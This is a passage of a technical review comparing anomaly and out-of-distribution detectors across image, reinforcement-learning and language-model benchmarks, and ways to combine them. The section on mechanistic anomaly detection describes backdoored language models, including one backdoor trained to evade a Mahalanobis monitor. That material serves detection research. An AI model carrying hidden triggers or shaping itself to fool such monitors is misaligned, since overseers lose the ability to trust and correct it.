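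BROAD's mean gives the single multi-label set as much weight as all four corruptions together. On the transformer, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector ranks tenth by this mean. If all 14 test sets had equal weight, it would have the best mean, at 83.1%, compared with 80.4% for the last-layer version. If the other four families share the remaining weight equally, the all-layer detector beats the last-layer version whenever multi-label images make up less than about 11% of the anomalies. A camera that usually photographs one object at a time could easily encounter so few multi-label images.

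Guille-Escuret and colleagues also observe that almost all the detectors are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no rival dominates them. By the family averages, this holds for 11 of the 17 on the transformer, 12 on ResNet-50, and 14 if a rival has to match a detector on both networks at once. Some detectors qualify only narrowly. On ResNet-50, ASH, which removes most of the weaker internal values before scoring, would dominate the energy score if it were not 0.01 points behind on corruptions.

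SHE does not lead on any family of anomalies, but on ResNet-50 it has the highest mean score and the highest score on its worst family. It is also the only one of the 17 detectors whose AUROC stays above 50% on all 14 test sets for both networks, though its lowest result is only 52.3%. With 17 detectors compared on one benchmark, this consistency may be partly luck. Still, a detector that is second or third everywhere can suit a user who cannot predict the anomalies, and ranking detectors separately for each family would hide this strength. The BROAD paper instead combines several scores to make detection more consistent.

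### Many detectors, one family

OpenOOD v1.5 compares more detectors than BROAD, on more kinds of normal data, but all its anomalies come from unknown classes. Its tests contain no random noise, fooling images or attacks, and its full-spectrum setting counts corrupted photographs as normal. A detector that scores best on OpenOOD may therefore accept a black frame or an attacked image.

Zhang and colleagues tuned detectors on validation anomalies whose classes do not occur in the test sets. This keeps the test classes out of tuning, but the validation anomalies are still photographs of unknown classes, so the detectors are tuned for the same kind of anomaly they are tested on. For the three smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results.

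The next table gives AUROCs in percent for six post-hoc detectors, with the harder "near" group before the easier "far" group. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a temperature fitted on normal data, then takes the maximum softmax probability.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
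| Temperature scaling | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 84.3 | 73.0 / 90.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method performs best throughout. ASH beats maximum softmax by more than ten points on ImageNet's far group but loses to it by about as much on CIFAR-10. GradNorm, which came second on BROAD's transformer, is barely better than chance on CIFAR-10. Network design alone doesn't explain these changes, because the first three columns all use ResNet-18. Rankings also change between near and far anomalies for the same normal data. On ImageNet, nearest neighbours trails maximum softmax by five points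 on the near group and leads it by five on the far group.

Temperature scaling is the only post-hoc method in the full comparison that beats maximum softmax on all eight averages. It is also the smallest modification, and its lead ranges from 0.1 to 2.3 points. The smallest lead is well within the variation between training runs. For unknown classes at least, large improvements over the baseline have come with losses elsewhere.

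Methods that change how the network learns also lack generality. RotPred, which trains a network to recognise rotated images as well as classes, and LogitNorm, which holds the size of the logits constant during training, did better than any post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Outlier exposure scored 88.3% on the near group for CIFAR-100, far ahead of the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its auxiliary photographs, which resemble one of the near test sets. It scored 81.4% on the far group, behind several methods that used no outliers.

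How a network is trained can also matter as much as the choice of detector. When the network was trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each image, ASH's score on ImageNet's near group rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, while maximum softmax gained only 1.5 points.

### Which rankings survive a change of network

The absence of an overall winner is weak evidence that detectors specialise. If 17 detectors were equally good and chance alone decided which led on each of five families, one of them would lead on all five only about once in 84,000 trials. Large reversals that recur on another network are stronger evidence.

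By that standard, two results are solid. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector was best on attacks and worst on multi-label images on both of BROAD's networks. The two best detectors on multi-label images were also the same on both networks, and both use softmax probabilities. They were maximum softmax and DOCTOR, which uses the squares of all the class probabilities. Two plausible labels for one image tend to divide the probability between them, and both detectors measure that division.

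Much of the overall ranking by mean AUROC changes between the transformer and ResNet-50. Of the 17 detectors, the last-layer Mahalanobis detector falls from first on the transformer to 15th on ResNet-50, GradNorm falls from second to ninth, and SHE rises from seventh to first. The rank correlation is about 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

The network's architecture may explain some of these changes. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, their two best post-hoc detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did better. They suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on such networks. In BROAD, too, ASH helped on ResNet-50, where it raised the energy score's AUROC on attacks from 59.6% to 69.6%, but it made no difference to any family average on the transformer.

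In BROAD, Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that detection usually worked better on their transformer, while in OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage over ResNets. But they tested different transformers. BROAD's classified 85.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly and OpenOOD's 81.1%, and a difference in training data could also affect detection. Knowing that a network is a vision transformer is therefore not enough to predict which detector will work on it. All these networks date from 2023 or earlier, which is another reason to treat the rankings as examples rather than advice for a current model.

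### Scoring the classifier as well

A system can score perfectly on either benchmark and still be useless. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, points out that a model could score well on the standard measures by rejecting unknown classes accurately, even if it gave random labels to every input it accepted. Papers often report the classifier's accuracy separately, but measure it before the detector has rejected anything.

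Spratling therefore tests the classifier and its rejection rule together, on five types of data: clean, corrupted and adversarial images of known classes, images of unknown classes, and unrecognisable images. The last type includes noise and fooling images, which BROAD leaves out. The system should accept images of known classes and label them correctly, however far they lie from the training data, and reject the other two types. Accepting a corrupted image of a dog that the network still recognises is thus a success here, but a miss in BROAD's main test.

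Spratling also wants the same rejection rule, threshold and parameters to be used for all the data, because improving performance on one type can worsen it on another. A classifier trained to tolerate changes in appearance may also become more confident about unknown objects, and one that readily rejects unfamiliar images may also reject corrupted images of known objects. Both classifiers would look like improvements if they were tested on each type of data separately, with different thresholds. In Spratling's benchmark, even networks trained with the methods researchers consider most robust made mistakes on some types of data.

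The drawback of using one measure for everything is that it combines the classifier's errors with the detector's. A poor result could come from either, and a team that can replace only the detector needs to know which. Spratling's benchmark is suited to choosing a complete system, while BROAD is suited to choosing a detector for a network already in place.

### Disturbances to a reinforcement-learning agent

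Anomalies also take different forms for a reinforcement-learning agent, which chooses a series of actions and learns from the rewards. A sensor may fail, an engine may stick, or the same action may start to have a different effect. *OOD-RL-Bench*, by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, tests eight detectors on nine such disturbances in LunarLander, a simulation of landing a small spacecraft. The agent sees eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four actions.

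Each detector learns from 30 undisturbed episodes of at most 500 steps. The test has 20 episodes for each disturbance, which always starts at step 166. For five disturbances, Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded observations. For the other four, they changed the simulation itself as it ran, because a stuck engine changes the spacecraft's path and therefore all the agent's later observations.

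Three detectors account for all nine wins. The time-series detector summarises the last few steps with statistics such as averages and slopes. The density detector measures how rare the current values are among normal ones. The dynamics detector predicts the next state from the current state and action, and scores the prediction error. The table gives the average delay, in steps, before an alarm, counting an episode with no alarm as 334 steps.

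| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to observations | time series | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor values dropping to zero | time series | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sensor values shuffled in time | time series | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all observations | density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | dynamics | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine | density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
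| Every movement exaggerated | dynamics | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movement exaggerated only when the main engine fires | dynamics | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movement gradually exaggerated | dynamics | 0.869 | 326.1 |

As with image classifiers, each detector does well on the anomalies that change what it measures. Delayed observations, for example, are ordinary values that arrive late, so a detector of rare values does not flag them, but they no longer match a prediction made from the previous state and action. Mahalanobis distance led on none of the nine, although it had seemed a natural choice for shifted observations.

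The dynamics detector has both the highest mean AUROC and the best worst case in this benchmark. Its mean is 0.874, against 0.839 for the time-series detector. Its lowest result must be the 0.636 on movement exaggerated by the main engine, because a lower value elsewhere would be incompatible with that mean, and every other detector scores below 0.636 on that disturbance. The results therefore show only that none of these eight detectors is best on every kind of anomaly, not that strength on one kind inherently brings insensitivity to another, as *OOD-RL-Bench* concludes.

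The dynamics detector would still be a poor alarm at the threshold used, because it never raised an alarm in the episodes with main-engine exaggeration. When every movement was exaggerated, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC than the dynamics detector (0.899 against 0.927) but raised the alarm after 27 steps on average instead of 297. Part of this gap arises because Mittag and colleagues set the dynamics detector's threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. A fair comparison of delays would set the thresholds so that every detector had the same false-alarm rate.

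The Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast nearby trajectories move apart, appeared to be among the best until the benchmark controlled for time. Comparing its scores after step 166 with its scores before gave a mean AUROC of 0.901. But the same comparison gave 0.812 on episodes with no disturbance, because the score rises as an episode goes on. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each disturbed episode with an undisturbed one from the same starting seed, at the same steps. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC then fell to 0.539, close to chance, while the dynamics detector's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

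Matching for time, like BROAD's control set of single-object photographs, removes a difference unrelated to the anomaly, but other such differences remain. Once an engine sticks, the two spacecraft soon reach different places, and a detector may respond to the new position rather than the fault itself. Such a detector is still useful for raising an alarm, but less useful for finding out what went wrong.

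The results also depend on the strength of each disturbance. The dynamics detector's AUROC for exaggerated movement rises from 0.608 at a tenth of the maximum strength to 0.927 at eight tenths. An average over nine disturbances therefore depends on the strength chosen for each one, as well as its weight. The rankings come from one simulation and one trained agent, so they are an illustration, and Mittag and colleagues present them as such.

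### Unusual mechanisms in language models

Researchers have extended anomaly detection for language models beyond unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a network produces through an unusual internal process, even when the input and output both look ordinary. A standard test case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and activated by a particular trigger.

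Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on a milder kind of hidden behaviour. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. Each detector learned from easy questions with names that called for correct answers. The test used hard questions and new names, so even the normal inputs were unfamiliar and a detector could not succeed just by flagging unfamiliar prompts.

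An earlier version of the data used only two names, Alice for correct answers and Bob for faulty ones, and detection was better on nearly all tasks. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were partly recognising the name, a shortcut comparable to recognising the camera in an image test.

With the more varied data, detection was still perfect on some tasks and almost absent on others. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors, with the best detector's result in brackets.

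| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Multiplication | 0.886 (1.000) | 0.921 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

Both models learned the faulty rule for sentiment, so the weak results on that task are due to the detectors. The populations task is harder to interpret, because the correct answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones. Across all tasks, detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

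Johnston and colleagues also measured to what extent different detectors succeed on the same tasks. For each combination of task and layer, they compared the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector with that of another detector. The correlation was 0.97 with the local outlier factor, which also used the model's activations (its internal values). It was only 0.60 with a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. The formula therefore mattered much less than what the detector measured. Because these correlations compare AUROCs rather than scores for single inputs, two detectors with a correlation of 0.97 could still miss different inputs.

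Attribution did worse than activations on average, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. The reverse was much rarer. No detector was effective on all tasks and both models.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their detector changes the network's weights slightly, many times over, and records how its loss (the measure of error used in training) changes on the test input and on a set of trusted inputs. Two inputs that rely on the same mechanism should respond similarly to each change. With $w$ for the changed weights, $z_i$ for the $n$ trusted inputs and $\hat y$ for the network's original answer to input $x$, the basic version of the anomaly score is

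$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The minus sign keeps higher scores for anomalies. Using the network's own answer means that the detector doesn't need to know the right one.

They compared it with four activation-based detectors on small language models with backdoors. The table gives AUROCs for three of the five detectors on Gemma 2 2B. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

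| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, early in training | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, later in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, hidden from Mahalanobis | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis detected the fixed phrase well once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, but was close to chance when the model had to infer the user's job from a biography. In the last row, training penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish triggered inputs from normal ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their own detector, functional attribution, as invariant to this attack. However, the model was not trained to evade functional attribution, so this did not test that detector against an adaptive attack.

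On image classifiers with backdoors, the best version that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven earlier defences. The score combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, and doing nothing gives 0.5. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score on the test data, so a user would probably get somewhat lower scores.

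The advantage disappears on unknown classes. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests, functional attribution reached AUROCs of 86.5% on near anomalies and 90.4% on far ones, slightly below maximum softmax at 88.0% and 90.7%. On CIFAR-100, functional attribution was slightly worse than maximum softmax on near anomalies and about three points better on far ones. For these tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure of change in all the class probabilities and used different sampling settings. The backdoor and unknown-class results therefore come from two versions of the detector and don't show how either version would perform on both.

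They also ran normal, backdoored, PGD-attacked and house-number images through one CIFAR-10 network and mapped the correlations between them in two dimensions. Each kind of image formed its own clusters. In another experiment, the method separated the two kinds of answer in quirky language models. The clusters suggest that the correlations contain usable information about each kind of input, but a detector that judges one input at a time may not be able to use all of it. The measurements are also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the detectors based on activations.

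## Combining detectors to cover every kind of anomaly

A user who can't predict whether anomalies will be unknown classes, noise or attacks could run several detectors at once. The argument for this assumes that every family of anomalies has at least one detector that catches it, that a combination catches whatever any of its members would catch, and that combining detectors doesn't flag more normal inputs.

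The benchmarks support the claim that each family of anomalies has its own detector, with some gaps. On BROAD's ResNet-50, for example, only GradNorm has an AUROC above 64% on BigGAN images. The claim can't be checked for a family nobody has thought of. The other two premises conflict, because a combination can keep both all its members' alarms and the old false alarm rate only if the detectors flag the same normal inputs.

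### The false-alarm budget

Suppose $m$ detectors each flag a share $a$ of normal inputs, independently of one another, and the system raises an alarm when any of them does. Its false alarm rate is

$$1-(1-a)^m$$

Three detectors at 5% each give 14.3%. To hold the total at 5%, each detector may flag only about 1.7% of normal inputs.

Each detector catches fewer anomalies at the stricter thresholds. If a detector's scores are Gaussian and a family of anomalies raises them all by the same amount, a detector that catches 90% of these anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate catches 79% at 1.7%, and one that catches 50% at 5% catches only 32% at 1.7%. Two other detectors that don't respond to this family add one or two percentage points to the detection rate through chance alarms.

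The combined false alarm rate depends on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap. If three detectors each flag 5% of normal inputs and never flag the same one, together they flag 15%. If the three are identical, the total stays at 5%, but the extra two catch no additional anomalies. The best detectors to combine flag the same normal inputs but catch different anomalies. Detectors often overlap on both, like the two activation-based detectors for language models that succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

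A designer can set the threshold without knowing how the detectors' scores are correlated. The designer replaces each anomaly score with its p-value, the share of normal inputs that score at least as high, then uses the smallest p-value as the combined score and chooses a threshold that flags 5% of a separate set of normal inputs. The designer can also divide the 5% unequally, for instance by allowing one detector to flag 4% of normal inputs and two others 0.5% each. This favours the anomaly families that the first detector catches, so it requires the same judgement as choosing mixture weights.

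### Adding scores or keeping alarms separate

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) uses two Gaussian scores to show why adding scores can fail. If an anomaly raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the sum doesn't change. The paper proposes testing each score separately instead. For two scores, its basic rule raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%, which gives 5% false alarms when the scores are independent. The table compares adding the scores and testing them separately with using the first detector alone, for independent scores with a standard deviation of 1.

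| Change in the two scores | First detector alone | Sum of scores | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 26% | 5% | 17% |
| +1, +1 | 26% | 41% | 32% |
| +2, 0 | 64% | 41% | 53% |

Adding two detectors' scores works best when both respond to the anomaly. When only one responds, testing each score separately works better than adding them, but using only the detector that responds works better still. A specialized detector should therefore usually beat a combination on the kind of anomaly it specializes in.

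Magesh and colleagues also prove a bound on the false alarm rate for any number of scores, however the scores depend on each other. The bound applies to the particular set of normal inputs used to compute the p-values. They give no such guarantee for the detection rate, since such a guarantee would require information about the anomalies.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes several other rules for combining p-values, including Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. With two independent detectors and a 5% false alarm rate, Fisher's method flags an input with p-values of 0.09 and 0.09 but accepts one with 0.01 and 0.90. Testing each p-value separately would accept the first input and flag the second.

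Fisher's usual threshold assumes that the detectors are independent. If two detectors are duplicates, it flags 9.3% of normal inputs instead of 5%. Brown's correction adjusts the threshold for correlation. *Combine and Conquer* points out that this leaves the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Correlation can also affect which rule works best. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) combined two scores with a correlation of −0.014 on normal images, and Fisher's method did better than the harmonic mean of the p-values, which suits correlated scores.

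### Two layers in one score

Zhao and colleagues' 2021 detector averages the scores from its early-layer and logit boundaries with equal weights, using the pair fitted to the class that the network assigns to the input. Because the two scores have different scales, the detector first rescales each so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This rescaling is sensitive to outliers. If one input scores 100 at one layer and all the others score between 0 and 1, the others fall in the bottom hundredth of that layer's scale, and their ranking depends almost entirely on the other layer's score.

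The table compares this detector with the better of Mahalanobis and the early-layer detector (ELO) on each set, using VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the detection rate at 5% false alarms, in percent.

| Anomalies | Better single detector | Its result | Two layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ELO | 96.5 / 84.7 | 97.5 / 85.6 |
| SVHN | ELO | 97.2 / 87.4 | 95.7 / 68.1 |
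| FGSM | ELO | 98.6 / 92.4 | 99.2 / 96.7 |
| BIM-a | Mahalanobis | 97.3 / 85.9 | 94.1 / 63.6 |
| BIM-b | Mahalanobis | 76.0 / 2.3 | 81.5 / 15.8 |
| JSMA | Mahalanobis | 98.7 / 96.9 | 97.1 / 83.6 |
| CW | Mahalanobis | 97.0 / 86.2 | 96.5 / 81.2 |

The combined detector's AUROC is never more than about three points below that of the better single detector. But its detection rate is 22 points lower on BIM-a and 19 points lower on SVHN, so most of the loss from combining doesn't show up in AUROC. The combined detector is still a safer choice than either single detector for a user who expects all of these anomalies, because ELO detects only 1.5% of BIM-a images and Mahalanobis only 23% of SVHN images.

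Across all five networks, the combined detector had the best AUROC on 14 of 18 OOD tests and the best or joint best on 10 of 25 attack tests. Its advantage over ELO comes partly from fitting a separate, tighter boundary to each class, not only from adding a layer.

Zhao and colleagues remark that combining the results of an OOD detector and an attack detector could not beat the better of the two on either family. They give no figures for these combinations, but the remark agrees with the Gaussian example, where a detector that doesn't respond to an anomaly only dilutes the score of one that does. This is a reason not to expect a combination to lead on every family, but it could still come second on all of them, which may be all a user needs.

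### Weights learned from anomalies

A designer with examples of anomalies can learn the weights instead of fixing them in advance, as Lee, Lee and colleagues did for the layers of their Mahalanobis detector. The usual check is to fit the weights on part of an anomaly set and test them on the rest. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared this check with a harder one, fitting the weights on several OOD datasets and testing them on a different one. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100.

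The starting point is a fixed formula that needs no example anomalies. It compares an input's distance to the nearest class with the variance of its distances to all classes. The learned combinations use either the full feature vector or 13 scores computed from the class distances. The table gives AUROCs in percent, first under the usual check and then with the whole dataset held out.

| Combination | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
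|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 89.1 / 89.1 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| 13 scores, linear weights | 92.1 / 90.2 | 85.2 / 80.4 |
| 13 scores, neural network | 93.4 / 89.8 | 87.6 / 79.8 |
| Full features, linear weights | 98.9 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, linear weights on the 13 scores appear to improve on the fixed formula by 4.4 points, but they lose 0.4 points on a new dataset. Lee and Kang conclude that most of the apparent gain comes from recognising the particular dataset. Tuning only one number on a standard validation set did not inflate the results in this way.

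All the anomalies in this experiment were from unknown classes, so it didn't test moving from unknown classes to attacks. The loss could be greater there, because that is a larger change than moving between two collections of photographs.

### A density model over several scores

BROAD's ensemble learns which combinations of scores are common among normal images and treats rare combinations as anomalous. It needs no examples of anomalies. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built it as follows:

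1. They measured the correlations between existing detectors' scores on normal ImageNet photographs. From each group of highly correlated detectors, they kept the one that best identified the network's ordinary errors. They also dropped two detectors that were nearly useless for finding those errors. This left eight scores for the vision transformer and a different set of eight for ResNet-50.
2. They computed these scores for a separate set of 45,000 normal images and kept the images that the network classified correctly. A misclassified image can have unusual scores, which would make the model too tolerant.
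3. They fitted a mixture of $n$ Gaussians to the resulting eight-dimensional points. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each point is to belong to each Gaussian and updating the Gaussians to match.
4. They tried five values of $n$ from 1 to 20 and chose 10, again by how well the model identified ordinary errors.

For a new input with scores $s$, the model computes

$$p(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_i,\Sigma_i), \qquad \text{anomaly score} = -\log p(s)$$

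where $\pi_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th Gaussian, $\mu_i$ its centre and $\Sigma_i$ its covariance matrix.

Two scores and a single Gaussian are enough to show what this adds. Let both scores have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 on normal inputs. One input scores 1.5 on both, and another scores 1.5 on the first and −1.5 on the second. Each of these values is ordinary by itself, since about 13% of normal inputs lie at least that far from the mean. The squared distance from the centre, adjusted for the correlation, is

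$$\frac{s_1^2 - 2(0.8)\,s_1 s_2 + s_2^2}{1-0.8^2}$$

This is 2.5 for the first input and 22.5 for the second. About 29% of normal inputs lie at least as far out as the first, but only one in 77,000 lies as far out as the second. The second input would pass a separate test on each score, and summing the scores would place it exactly at the average.

An attack can make detectors disagree in this way. On PGD images computed against ResNet-50 itself, the last-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 88.2%, while maximum logit had 18.5% because the attack made the network unusually confident. Adding the two scores would partly cancel them out. The density model can use both, because an unusually low anomaly score is also rare among normal images. The transformer's set of eight scores, applied to ResNet-50, reached 91.6% on these images, higher than any single detector.

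The density model fails when an anomaly gets scores typical of normal images. On BigGAN images, the ensemble designed for ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 47.7%, while GradNorm, one of its members, reached 75.7% alone.

### What BROAD's ensemble gained

The next table compares the ensemble designed for each network with the best single detector on each family. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Family | Transformer: best single | Transformer: ensemble | ResNet-50: best single | ResNet-50: ensemble |
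|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown classes | 97.4 | 95.0 | 81.6 | 80.4 |
| Attacks | 85.6 | 82.7 | 71.5 | 75.2 |
| Synthetic images | 77.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| Corruptions | 95.6 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Several labels | 72.5 | 73.3 | 67.5 | 60.8 |
| Mean | 85.8 | 84.4 | 75.5 | 73.9 |

The ensemble leads in only three of the ten comparisons, but the "best single" columns use a different detector for each anomaly family, which requires knowing the family in advance. The ensemble comes within two points of those results on both networks. On the transformer, its mean is 84.42%, compared with 77.56% for the last-layer Mahalanobis detector, which is the best single detector when the same one is used for every family.

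The gain on ResNet-50 is much smaller. The ensemble's mean of 73.87% is 1.94 points above that of the best single detector, SHE, at 71.93%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues claim an improvement of 4.04 points, but that is the gap to ReAct, which has a mean of 69.83% in the same table. The gain also depends on the number of Gaussians. In a separate comparison, the ensemble's mean was 71.85% with one Gaussian, 73.46% with ten and 71.44% with 20. On the transformer, one Gaussian was enough for 82.91%, so most of the gain there comes from modelling the scores jointly rather than from using more Gaussians.

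Combining detectors also improves the lowest result across anomaly families only on the transformer, from 65.2% with GradNorm to 73.3%. On ResNet-50, the combination's lowest result is 60.8%, compared with 60.9% for SHE.

The full ensembles are slow because some of their detectors need several passes through the network. A forward pass is the computation the classifier needs for its ordinary answer. Including that pass, the ensemble designed for the transformer takes the equivalent of 11.53 forward passes on that network, and the one designed for ResNet-50 takes 10.92. Running the transformer's ensemble on ResNet-50 takes the most, at 13.92.

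A fast version uses only maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy and two Mahalanobis scores, and adds 25% overhead to a forward pass on the transformer and 19% on ResNet-50. Its mean is 82.65% on the transformer, which keeps most of the gain, and 72.27% on ResNet-50, which is almost level with SHE. For error detection, the fast version had the best mean of any method on both networks, although maximum softmax was still better on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

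These AUROCs may hide larger losses at a fixed false alarm rate, as they did for Zhao and colleagues' detector.

### Choosing detectors for the data at hand

A system can measure which detectors work on the data it receives instead of using the same combination everywhere. In *SABRE* (August 2026), Wisell and Sekeh tested this idea with encoders that represent images and text in the same space, such as CLIP. Their system has nine detectors and uses three language-model agents to choose among them, summarise their results and judge their reliability.

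The need for such a system is clearest on microscope images of colorectal tissue, where five tissue types were the normal inputs and three others were the anomalies. The table gives AUROCs in percent for this test and for a test on photographs, where the normal inputs were 100 ImageNet classes. Concept matching scores an image by its similarity to the names of the known classes.

| Detector | iNaturalist photographs | Colorectal tissue |
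|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 87.9 | 29.9 |
| Energy | 98.5 | 43.6 |
| Concept matching | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1 | 79.6 |

The three detectors based on confidence or class names fell below chance on tissue. Using an encoder trained on biomedical images raised the maximum softmax detector's score to 70.8%, but that detector was still the weakest of the nine.

To judge reliability, SABRE computes each detector's AUROC, $A$, on a small labelled sample from the place where it will work. The detector's weight is

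$$w=\max(0,\;2A-1)$$

For each image, SABRE runs up to three detectors. It converts each detector's score to the share of normal sample images that score lower, then takes a weighted average of these shares. A detector with an AUROC of 0.74 gets a weight of 0.48, and one with an AUROC of 0.5 or less gets zero.

On the main tissue test, SABRE's AUROC was about 76%, compared with 79.9% for the best fixed detector and 32.9% for the worst. Across three tissue tests with two sizes of CLIP encoder, the full system beat the best fixed detector once, by 81.9% to 80.4%. On photographs, it stayed within about a point of the best detector.

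Almost all of the benefit comes from the weights. An unweighted average of all nine detectors had an AUROC of 68.6% on the main tissue test, and a weighted average had 78.7%. Choosing detectors at random but using the same weights gave 76.6%, slightly more than the language-model agents achieved, and required fewer detector runs per image.

The labelled sample that supplies SABRE's weights could also be used to pick a single detector, although Wisell and Sekeh say that a deployed system can't identify the best fixed detector in advance. On the main tissue test, Mahalanobis tied for the highest weight and was also the best detector in their benchmark. The natural control is therefore to use only the detector with the highest AUROC on the labelled sample, but their comparison doesn't include it.

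SABRE also needs labelled anomalies, 75 in the default setting, from the same source as the test anomalies. Its results show that a system can adapt to a new domain once somebody has found some anomalies there, but not that it can detect an unforeseen family of anomalies.

Giving each detector a single weight can also discard one that works well on only one kind of anomaly. For example, if a detector has an AUROC of 95% on attacks and 5% on unknown classes, and the sample contains equal numbers of each, its overall AUROC is 50% and its weight is zero.

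### Testing a combination

In a fair test, the combination has a single threshold, set to give 5% false alarms on normal inputs that weren't used to build it. Each member is also tested alone at the same false alarm rate. Detection rates for each family of anomalies then show where the combination detects more than its members and where it detects less. Adversarial images have to be optimised against the combined score, because images optimised against one member don't show how well the whole combination resists attack.

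Evaluations should also compare a combination with learned weights against simpler uses of the same information, such as an equal average or the single detector that did best on the tuning data. Removing one detector at a time shows whether coverage of a family of anomalies depends on a single detector. For example, if the combination detects far fewer attacks without the Mahalanobis scores, it probably covers attacks because its designers included a detector for them, and the result is little evidence of how well it covers other families.

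Even if designers hold out each known family of anomalies in turn, they can still include a detector that suits the held-out family. BROAD's ensemble learned only from normal images, but the same researchers chose both the candidate detectors and the five families.

In a stricter test, someone outside the design team chooses a family of anomalies and keeps it secret. The designers submit the combination with its scores, weights and threshold fixed, and the outsider runs it once, along with each member detector and an equally weighted average of their scores. The outsider should also check that the images differ from normal ones in the intended way, not just in file format or source. Each secret family gives only one result, and later combinations need a new family because publishing the result reveals the old one.
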